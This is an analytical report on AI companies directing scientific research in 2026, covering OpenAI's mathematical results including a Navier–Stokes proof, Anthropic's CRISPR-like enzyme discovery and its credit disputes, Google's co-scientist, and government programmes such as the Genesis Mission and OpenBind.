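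Another large study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026), is more favourable to AI. It compared over a million papers from 2004 to 2024 and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on this measure. Papers that applied an existing AI model to a problem tended to combine existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted a model to a field were more likely to introduce new terms.

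This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues. Each paper can bring together literatures that are rarely combined, even if many papers do so in similar ways. The first geologist to use a neural network does this, and so does the first to use one on a different kind of rock. The measure of creativity also includes citations, which AI papers attract anyway. Ding and colleagues mention a study of US National Institutes of Health grants that comes closer to how scientists use chatbots. It found that proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

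The most direct evidence on chatbots is mixed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Older models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. No model proposed unprompted that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely. An analysis of 39 million papers found that the range of ideas narrowed after ChatGPT's release and that claims of no effect became much rarer.

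That last comparison is a simple before and after. Every field got ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and the years after 2022 differed from the years before in other ways. James Evans also co-wrote the study by Hao and colleagues, so the two are not independent. The finding about reasoning models deserves more weight than it usually gets in this debate, because it suggests that sameness was partly a fault of early chatbots. But wider-ranging suggestions will help only if scientists take them up, and the scientists in this study preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued a high chance of being right over novelty. Google's survey likewise found what Codreanu and colleagues call "a tilt toward safer questions", so some of the narrowing may come from scientists' own choices.

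These results make the engineered mice a less straightforward precedent for general models. Scientists put the mice to more varied uses once DuPont's restrictions ended, but a model, unlike a mouse, can suggest what to study. The variety came from thousands of people with different training and different local problems. A general model preserves that variety when scientists bring their own questions, as OpenAI's figures indicate they mostly do, but could reduce it when they ask the model for one. Developers or universities could limit that harm by showing scientists several dissimilar suggestions, or by telling them how many others have received the same one.

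A directed programme would probably not be more varied. None of these studies compares the topics that scientists choose with those that a developer chooses, but the largest loss of range they estimate is about 5%, across hundreds of thousands of papers from every branch of natural science. A company that picks a few dozen problems would have to choose exceptionally well to cover a wider range than those papers do.

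## Case reports from mathematics: results from models that researchers cannot use

By October 2026, OpenAI had used a model unavailable outside the company to attempt about 4,000 research problems in mathematics, and had posted 722 manuscripts of results. Meanwhile, thousands of mathematicians had endorsed a protest against how AI companies were treating their field.

Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that produced it, so if keeping the model private harms mathematics, it must do so for some reason other than doubt about the result.

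### A declaration in June, results in August

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group of 16 then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

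One principle in the declaration is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. A readable proof from a secret model satisfies this principle, which doesn't cover how the proof was found. The working group also worried that researchers without access to private tools might fall behind in hiring and funding, and that questions might gain priority because machines can handle them, regardless of how deep experts think they are. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, mathematicians look for questions that could lead to new techniques, while companies may prefer ones that show off their models.

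The declaration mainly proposes public remedies, such as research laboratories independent of industry and publicly funded computing. It also suggests that mathematicians consider smaller, non-proprietary tools, even if results then take longer. It calls for companies' collaborations with mathematicians to meet the field's usual standards, but says much less about companies working on problems on their own, which soon became the main issue.

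At the start of August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. It had chosen problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least ten years, and it put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent the same amount on without solving them. The full cost per solution depends on that number. If the model solved all ten problems it tried, each solution cost under $2,000, but if it solved ten out of 200, the figure could be as high as $40,000.

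### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\nabla p + \nu \nabla^2 \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and **f** any outside force. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. For about 90 years nobody knew whether it always does, or whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

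On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that the speed of a fluid can become infinite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks. Its energy stays finite because it involves less and less fluid. For example, the energy of a round blob of radius r moving at speed v is proportional to v²r³, so if the radius halves while the speed doubles, the energy halves. The proof settles the official problem, which allows an outside force in the versions where the task is to prove that a breakdown, such as infinite speed, can occur. It leaves open whether the speed can become infinite in the same way without an outside force.

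OpenAI began work on 1 September, when its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. About 100 agents settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that succeeded ran around 10,000 agents at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

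The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this one problem. At an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, that would cost $3.9 million, so hardly any mathematics department could have afforded to do the same, even with access to the model.

OpenAI's proof also drew on earlier human work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the proof a milestone but pointed out that its strategy is closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. OpenAI's paper cites all three.

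### The rumour and the users

OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises Buckmaster's account. The two men had worked for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer.

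OpenAI says in its public statement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. The differences between the results are some evidence against copying. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for a fluid without viscosity under an outside force, while OpenAI's proof for such fluids needs no force, and OpenAI says the arguments differ significantly. It has also acknowledged that the pair proved their own result first.

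Even on OpenAI's account, though, a rumour about two users' progress changed what the company worked on, and it had 10,000 agents to put on the problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge ended up publishing in a hurry. The owners of earlier research tools seldom competed with their users like this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the central question of trust as whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished work. A mathematician who has doubts can keep her drafts off hosted models, but she will work more slowly. She can also keep quiet about her progress, at the expense of everyone else's.

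The rivalry between the two companies also affected who could be an author. OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

### The medallists' letter and the advisory group

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. The proxy used to work well because anyone who proved a famous conjecture had almost always developed new ideas and could explain them. Now a company can own a proof that none of its staff can explain.

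Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September, according to Martin Hairer (2026) in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. By then OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group and invite others. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including the Fields medallists Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Its members are unpaid and will advise any AI company, but companies do not have to follow their advice.

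Hairer expected the companies to use anything the group wrote as publicity. He joined anyway because he did not see how mathematicians could keep complaining if they refused to explain what better behaviour would look like. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that if the companies had any interest in academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to hold them to those standards.

The group's first task was urgent because on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI disclosed that the same model had by then solved over 100 problems, from most branches of the subject, that had defeated mathematicians for a long time. The company did not publish the solutions with the announcement, so a doctoral student three years into work on an open problem could not tell whether the model had already solved it.

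### What the advisory group recommended

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group claims the support of "a clear plurality" of them, which need not be a majority. It first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue.

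If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI advises that person to post a preprint, send the paper to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. Most of the advice covers results that nobody understands yet. The company should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper. It should put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. For each result it should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and it should formalise the proof if it can. It should also say how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve.

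The company should then pay for efforts to understand the results, but let mathematicians direct that work. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money. This is close to Polanyi's rule for funding science, that who distributes the money matters more than where it comes from.

According to a summary by Matteo Capucci (2026), the AGMAI group thinks companies would help mathematics more by simply giving all mathematicians equitable access to powerful models.

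### The release of 6 October

A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in fields including geometry, algebra and computer science, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

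The work was remarkably cheap. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That figure leaves out failures. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each success needed about 32 hours in total:

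$$3 \times \frac{4{,}000}{372} \approx 32$$

Even 32 hours is within reach of an ordinary mathematician. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had an advantage in both money and models, but for a typical result in October its only large advantage was the model. The average could still include a few very expensive successes.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) because of errors, a figure that excludes any errors found later. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That leaves roughly 400 for people to check line by line. If each took a specialist two weeks, checking them all would take about 16 years of full-time work.

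OpenAI consulted AGMAI before the release and followed part of its advice.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No tests of advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, and intends to continue |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own on GitHub, and is looking at community-hosted ones |
| A summary of the reasoning behind each result | Published ten summaries |
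| The estimated cost of each result | Published estimates of computing, in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formal proofs where possible | Supplied them for many of the results, and promised more |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on how many problems it tried |
| Proper citations and readable papers | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Money for human understanding, which independent institutions allocate | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

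OpenAI did best on what it could measure automatically and worst on what would have taken staff time or limited its freedom to choose. It turned down the request that AGMAI had put first.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* justifies continuing the tests by saying that the company wants to give scientists its best models, and that evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop such tools faster. This argument has some merit, because the olympiad is now too easy, unsolved problems are among the few hard tests left, and no solutions to them can have leaked into the training data. But a test needs only a sample of problems, so it is hard to see why OpenAI had to try 4,000, or why it could not have asked mathematicians which ones to use.

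The argument also depends on OpenAI releasing the model. On 6 October, 39 days after training began, the company said it was "working to responsibly release" the model but gave no date.

### How mathematicians reacted

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) objected most strongly. AHM (2026) complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work, that OpenAI had ignored the central point of AGMAI's advice, and that releasing over 700 files at once was a demonstration of power. It rejected OpenAI's view that the release advances the subject and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

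The results astonished other mathematicians. One paper proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the Proofs and Prompts blog, collected short signed responses in the days after the release. The respondents chose to write in, so the responses show the range of opinion but not how common each view was. Roman Sauer recognised his own favourite trick in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and concluded that mathematicians have to widen their idea of what they do. Nicholas Williams pointed out that people still have to work out which conjectures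 are good, but felt sad for those who, like him, enjoy solving problems. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

Henry Wilton cares about more than a dozen of the problems on the list and expects that checking and understanding the proofs will take months. He regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades and that gives the field structure and long-term goals. On this view, OpenAI used up a shared resource without asking. He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected problems or how often it failed. He is only partly right about failures, because the total of 4,000 gives an overall rate, though not the rate on problems as hard as the ones he cares about.

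Some of the disagreement is about who will gain. An anonymous American mathematician, in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), hopes that AI could weaken a system in which opportunities to do mathematics are deeply unequal. Tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, fears the reverse, because only some mathematicians can use frontier models and the models are much better in some niches than in others. Both could be right, depending on access. A good model that anyone can use would most help people without famous colleagues to ask, whereas one that only a company and its collaborators can use would further help people who are already advantaged.

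Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October and supported working with the companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government agencies, guided by the mathematical community and centred on students and other trainees. It recommends joint appointments, flexible leave and internships so that people can move between universities and companies. Some of this could help with the problems of October, since a number theorist on leave at an AI company could at least tell it which results need careful handling. But the summit offered no way to make a company accept guidance, and AGMAI had already found that a company can ignore much of it.

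The summit's proposals for universities may matter more, since departments can adopt them without anyone else's consent. It proposes that mathematicians put less weight on who proved something first, especially where an AI tool could have produced the argument with little work. It also proposes giving credit for turning a machine's proof into readable mathematics, and for partial progress that an AI result has overtaken. The summit suggests that departments might, for now, accept job applications with research statements that leave out future plans, although the choice of problem has always been a large part of a mathematician's reputation.

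### Anthropic's practice

Anthropic handled one important case differently. Its employee Alpöge worked with an outside professor for most of a year, and both men could explain their result, whereas OpenAI's staff started on Navier–Stokes within days of hearing a rumour. Smithsonian magazine notes that Alpöge had also used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. AGMAI asks for a named mathematician who understands the proof and answers for it, where possible. The Leiden Declaration likewise reserves credit and responsibility for people, but OpenAI signs its papers as a company, so a reader who can't follow a step has no named person to ask.

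These few cases are weak evidence of a general policy, and they come from a company that employs an unusually good mathematician. Anthropic also chose the target in its cryptography research. It had Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses, spent $100,000 on tokens, and instructed the model to avoid "low hanging fruit". AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

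### What is lost when the proof is correct

A proof that passes a computer check is equally certain whether it came from a secret model or a public one, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. Other mathematicians can use the theorem immediately. Closed access therefore does very little to reduce the reliability of the results that OpenAI has formalised.

Many of the complaints about October would apply to an open model too. If OpenAI had put the same model on general release in September, people would have typed in the famous conjectures within hours and posted proofs they did not understand. Students would still have lost their thesis problems, and referees would still have faced a flood of papers. The AHM and Bradford are largely concerned with what capable AI does to mathematics, and wider access might make some of those effects worse.

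Keeping the model private does cause other losses. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, woke up to find almost all the major open problems in the field on OpenAI's list. One was whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability. Wu had put it to ChatGPT many times without success, and guessed that the model was too old or had used too few tokens. With the internal model, Wu might have got the proof and would have known what to ask next. When a model is on general release, the first person to read a proof is usually someone who cared enough about the problem to ask. In October hundreds of proofs arrived at once, without named authors, and specialists had to find time to read them.

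A reader with access to the model can also use it to examine the proof. She might ask which assumptions the proof needs, drop one and see whether the argument still holds, or try the same method on a related problem. Without access, she has the manuscript, perhaps a summary of the reasoning, and a weaker public model. The public model can probably explain most of the steps, but it is less likely to extend an argument that it could not have found.

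The model's failures are also useful to know about. It made no progress on about 3,600 problems, and a mathematician would want to know that before working on one of them for three years. AGMAI asked companies only for the number of comparable problems the model had failed to solve. A list would be more useful, although it would also show a company's rivals where its model is weak. Researchers who can use the model can try their own problems without waiting for a list.

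How much this matters depends heavily on how long the model stays private. If OpenAI releases it three months after the October results, mathematicians will have received those theorems at most about three months earlier than if they had waited to find them with the released model, and they will have gone without the tool for the same three months. Both the benefit and the loss are fairly small in that case. If the company always keeps a stronger model in reserve, the benefit and loss recur with each generation, and Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* predicts that nearly all the discoveries will come from private labs and the researchers with access to them.

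Some effects of delaying a model's release are permanent, however short the delay. A conjecture can have only one first proof, and the well-known problems that helped students enter a subject will still be solved when the model goes on sale. The case for a company doing this work itself is weakest for results that took three hours of ordinary computing, since mathematicians could have obtained these themselves within weeks of a release. The case is stronger for a problem the size of Navier–Stokes, where somebody has to pay for 10,000 agents even with access to the model. OpenAI could give the largest runs to problems that outside mathematicians nominate, as observatories do with telescope time, and publish the failures along with the proofs.

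## Case reports from biology and government laboratories: programmes directed from the top

A claim about an enzyme, unlike a mathematical proof, needs experiments, so a company that wants to make discoveries in biology needs a laboratory. Anthropic has had one in the San Francisco Bay Area since spring 2026. It confirmed this only in September, a few days before announcing the laboratory's first discovery.

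### Anthropic's enzyme search

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to fight off viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around these enzymes. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

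In one report, an agent took a detour to read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the system in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* and call it ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, and occurs in very large viruses that infect bacteria.

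The DNA of many bacteria contains similar rows, known as CRISPR. Between the repeats are snippets from viruses that attacked the bacterium's ancestors. The bacterium copies the snippets into RNA, which guides a protein to cut matching DNA. ART has none of the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, but Anthropic's scientists found that its repeats produce distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. They have not shown that the enzyme is active and do not know what the system does for the virus.

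Japanese researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and 20 years passed before an experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses. Gene editing followed in 2012. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

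Spotting one odd cluster in such a large database is harder than the post suggests. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features a programmer chose beforehand, so it misses anything unexpected, and no person could read that much DNA. Claude noticed a feature nobody had told it to look for, so the search is a good demonstration of a method even if ART turns out to be useless.

The search was also cheap. Its 215.6 million tokens would cost about $6,500 at the $30 per million assumed for Navier–Stokes, roughly one six-hundredth of the cost of that proof. A university group with access to the model could have paid for it. Anthropic also had staff with relevant experience. Peter Yoon, the preprint's first author, had earlier led a similar search in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley. The Innovative Genomics Institute reported that his team there combined AlphaFold 2's predicted structures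 with older software to find unknown relatives of a CRISPR enzyme. This limits Von Hippel's argument that knowledge is hard to transfer, because a company can hire the people who have it.

Anthropic's accounts of how much Claude did alone are not quite consistent. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's scientists with only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the preprint, nobody intervened during the search, but the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

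### The objection from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzymes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had been studying them with his colleagues since then. They had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for over a year, but had not published anything. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with it in the process.

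Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information, but he did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Other scientists doubted the novelty for a different reason. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found something similar.

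Anthropic and Mestre could both be right about what they did. The DNA was public, so several groups could have found the repeats independently. Yoon and colleagues identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These help explain how Claude recognised the pattern, but not why an agent was looking beside that particular enzyme, so they don't settle the dispute. An outside auditor could search the training data for the Copenhagen team's nickname and notes, or rerun the search with a model trained before the team began using Claude. Either test would require Anthropic's agreement.

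Mestre has stopped using Claude.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A team that uses a hosted model has to trust a company that may be working on the same question. Buckmaster and Alpöge faced this problem when OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes. Biologists face it for longer, because they may need years of experiments between noticing something and publishing it.

Anthropic's account of its laboratory makes that trust harder. The company wrote that the work required "a single team" for everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Customers cannot verify that the company's scientists are unable to see their conversations, though this may well be true, and those scientists both improve the tool and compete with its users. The company's role had also changed quickly. In February, when Fortune (2026) reported on its partnerships with the Allen Institute and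 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Anthropic's Jonah Cool described agents that would take over slow analysis and coordination and leave the discoveries to scientists.

Most scientists will probably keep using the models anyway. Suppose a model saves a team six months on a project, and losing the race to publish would set the team back by the equivalent of two years' work. Using the model is then worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the race by more than 25 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but few projects carry a risk that high. A team with one unusual finding might reasonably decide differently, and could use an open-weight model on its own computers for that work. It could also leave a sealed, dated record of the finding with an archive. The record would prove when the team made the finding, but would not stop others from publishing first.

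The public did gain something from the competition, because biologists could read about ART in September, while the Copenhagen team's results were still private. A company that publishes early can help a field by shortening the time from a question to a usable finding, even if it hurts a rival.

Choosing a public target avoids much of the conflict. In August 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that two of the targets came from recent competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio, so that Claude could not look up earlier successes. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside firms. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Claude relied on open-source design and folding models. One run could use up to 12,500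 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $37,500 at $3 an hour. Many university laboratories could pay that for an important target.

### Google's co-scientist

Outside scientists supply the questions for Google's AI co-scientist. Google announced the system in February 2025 as a group of agents running on Gemini, and at first gave access only to selected "trusted testers".

A scientist starts by writing a goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a disease. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sums up the next part as agents that generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. One agent searches the literature and proposes ideas, and another criticises them as a referee would. A third stages debates between pairs of ideas and gives each idea a rating, as in chess. If two ideas have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the chance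 that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An idea rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their debates. Other agents group near-duplicates, combine or improve the highest-rated ideas, and pass on recurring criticisms to the next round. Gemini judges the debates, so a high rating reflects only Gemini's judgements of how persuasive an idea is, and someone still has to test it.

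Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, tested the system's suggestions for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. The system suggested three types of drug that alter how cells read their genes. Peltz's team tried them on miniature livers grown from human cells, and two of the three reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. Two drugs that Peltz had picked himself did not work. The team tested both sets of choices in the same experiment, but five drugs are far too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert.

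Steven O'Reilly, a biologist at the company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the result was not new because scientists already knew these drugs acted against fibrosis. A similar dispute arose over the system's best-known success. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not published, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. The co-scientist gave the same explanation as its top hypothesis within two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

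But his team had published a paper in 2023 showing that this DNA takes tails from viruses, and the system had that paper to work from. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were in print and said the system had put them together. Combining published results is useful, and a lot of good science consists of it, but it is a smaller achievement than the headlines implied. The test was also weaker than Peltz's because the testers already knew the answer.

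Google chose the testers, who then chose the questions, so it had some influence over which fields benefited first. King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power, but the danger looks limited for this kind of system because others can build one from models on general release. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built a similar system called Robin from commercial language models. Robin proposed treating a common cause of blindness with ripasudil, a drug that Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma, and tests on human cells supported the idea. *Nature* published the full co-scientist paper in 2026, directly before the Robin paper, and *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), by Google researchers, cites both.

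### OpenAI for Science

In autumn 2025 OpenAI started a group called OpenAI for Science under Kevin Weil, previously the company's chief product officer. The group set out to build a tool for other people's research. It hired a few academics, including the black-hole physicist Alex Lupsasca, and collected case studies in which outside scientists tried GPT-5 on their own problems. In January 2026 it released Prism, a free program for writing papers.

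OpenAI also picked some problems itself. In February 2026 it described a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory, to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* covered the result. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%, from $698 a gram to $422. This problem suits a directed programme because everyone can agree on the score and robots can measure it. But the project used only one easily measured protein, and it didn't compare GPT-5 with human experts or a standard optimisation program given the same robots and number of attempts.

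Weil left in April 2026, and OpenAI spread the group's work among its other research teams. Even so, OpenAI's largest directed efforts came afterwards, with the Erdős result in May and the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October. The people who train and test the models seem to have gained more say over which problems to work on, and they have their own reasons to prefer famous ones.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave many more outsiders access. By November 2026 its *Science* page listed the enlarged programme for academics and a new blog with researchers' accounts of using the models. The company now runs both directed projects and a general release, without a separate science division to represent outside researchers. Like the end of the AlphaFold team, the reorganisation shows how quickly a company can change a programme that scientists have started to rely on.

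### The Genesis Mission

Governments are slower to change course than AI developers, and they answer to different people. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

Officials set the challenges. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The president's science adviser could then work with other agencies to expand the list. The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. Some have a practical goal, such as building nuclear power stations faster, while others concern basic physics. All are broad enough to leave scientists a lot of choice about method, and often about the precise question.

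To work on them, the department is building the American Science and Security Platform, which joins the laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Many of these datasets come from decades of expensive experiments, and some are secret. If the platform makes even part of that data easier to use, it could help many projects that no official had thought of.

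In December 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and 19 other organisations signed agreements to take part. Google gave all 17 laboratories early access to the co-scientist. These companies are supplying possible competitors, just as Anthropic supplied Mestre's team, but a national government is in a much better position to negotiate than a research group in Copenhagen, which has to accept a company's standard terms or go without. Under the order, the department must write rules on who owns inventions and how to protect trade secrets.

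Outside researchers get access mainly by joining a project. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for teams from universities, companies and the laboratories, with awards from $500,000 for a nine-month project up to $15 million over three years. Like applying for telescope time, this process suits established groups best. Researchers who use the platform must also pass security checks, which could exclude some foreign scientists.

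The clearest products of the mission's first year are the means of doing research: the list of challenges, the agreements, the funding and the first parts of the platform. The order set a target of 270 days, or 21 August 2026, for demonstrating the platform on at least one challenge. That demonstration can prove that the parts connect, but not that science has sped up. The main goal of doubling scientific productivity in ten years is also difficult to check, because it requires growth of about 7% a year and there is no agreed way to measure productivity that precisely. The laboratories were also using AI long before the mission began, so a good result in 2026 may not be due to the mission.

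### Britain's OpenBind

Britain has a smaller programme that centralises a different decision. In 2025 the government committed up to £8 million to OpenBind, a project at the Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility near Oxford. The plan is to measure how about 500,000 drug-like molecules attach to proteins over five years, and to release the data openly. The government estimates that this would be 20 times as much data of this kind as the world had collected in 50 years.

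The government and its scientists chose which measurements to fund, but anyone can use the data. A university group could train a better version of Boltz on it, a drug company could use it in work on its secret compounds, and Google could use it too. OpenBind addresses the problem Channing and Ghosh identified, that researchers gain more in their careers from new models than from datasets. It also requires much less foresight from officials than the Genesis Mission, since the data can be useful even if nobody in government knows which disease it will help with. But OpenBind covers only one kind of measurement and does nothing to shorten clinical trials.

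### Could researchers have done as well?

Each directed programme here has at least one close relative that researchers ran themselves, usually with tools that other people had released.

| Task | Programme run or organised by a developer | Programme that researchers ran |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new enzyme systems | Anthropic found ART, function unknown | Feng Zhang's group at MIT found a family of RNA-guided systems and showed that some can cut human DNA |
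| Designing proteins that bind a target | Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets | The Virtual Lab at Stanford designed 92 nanobodies, two of which bound better to newer coronavirus variants |
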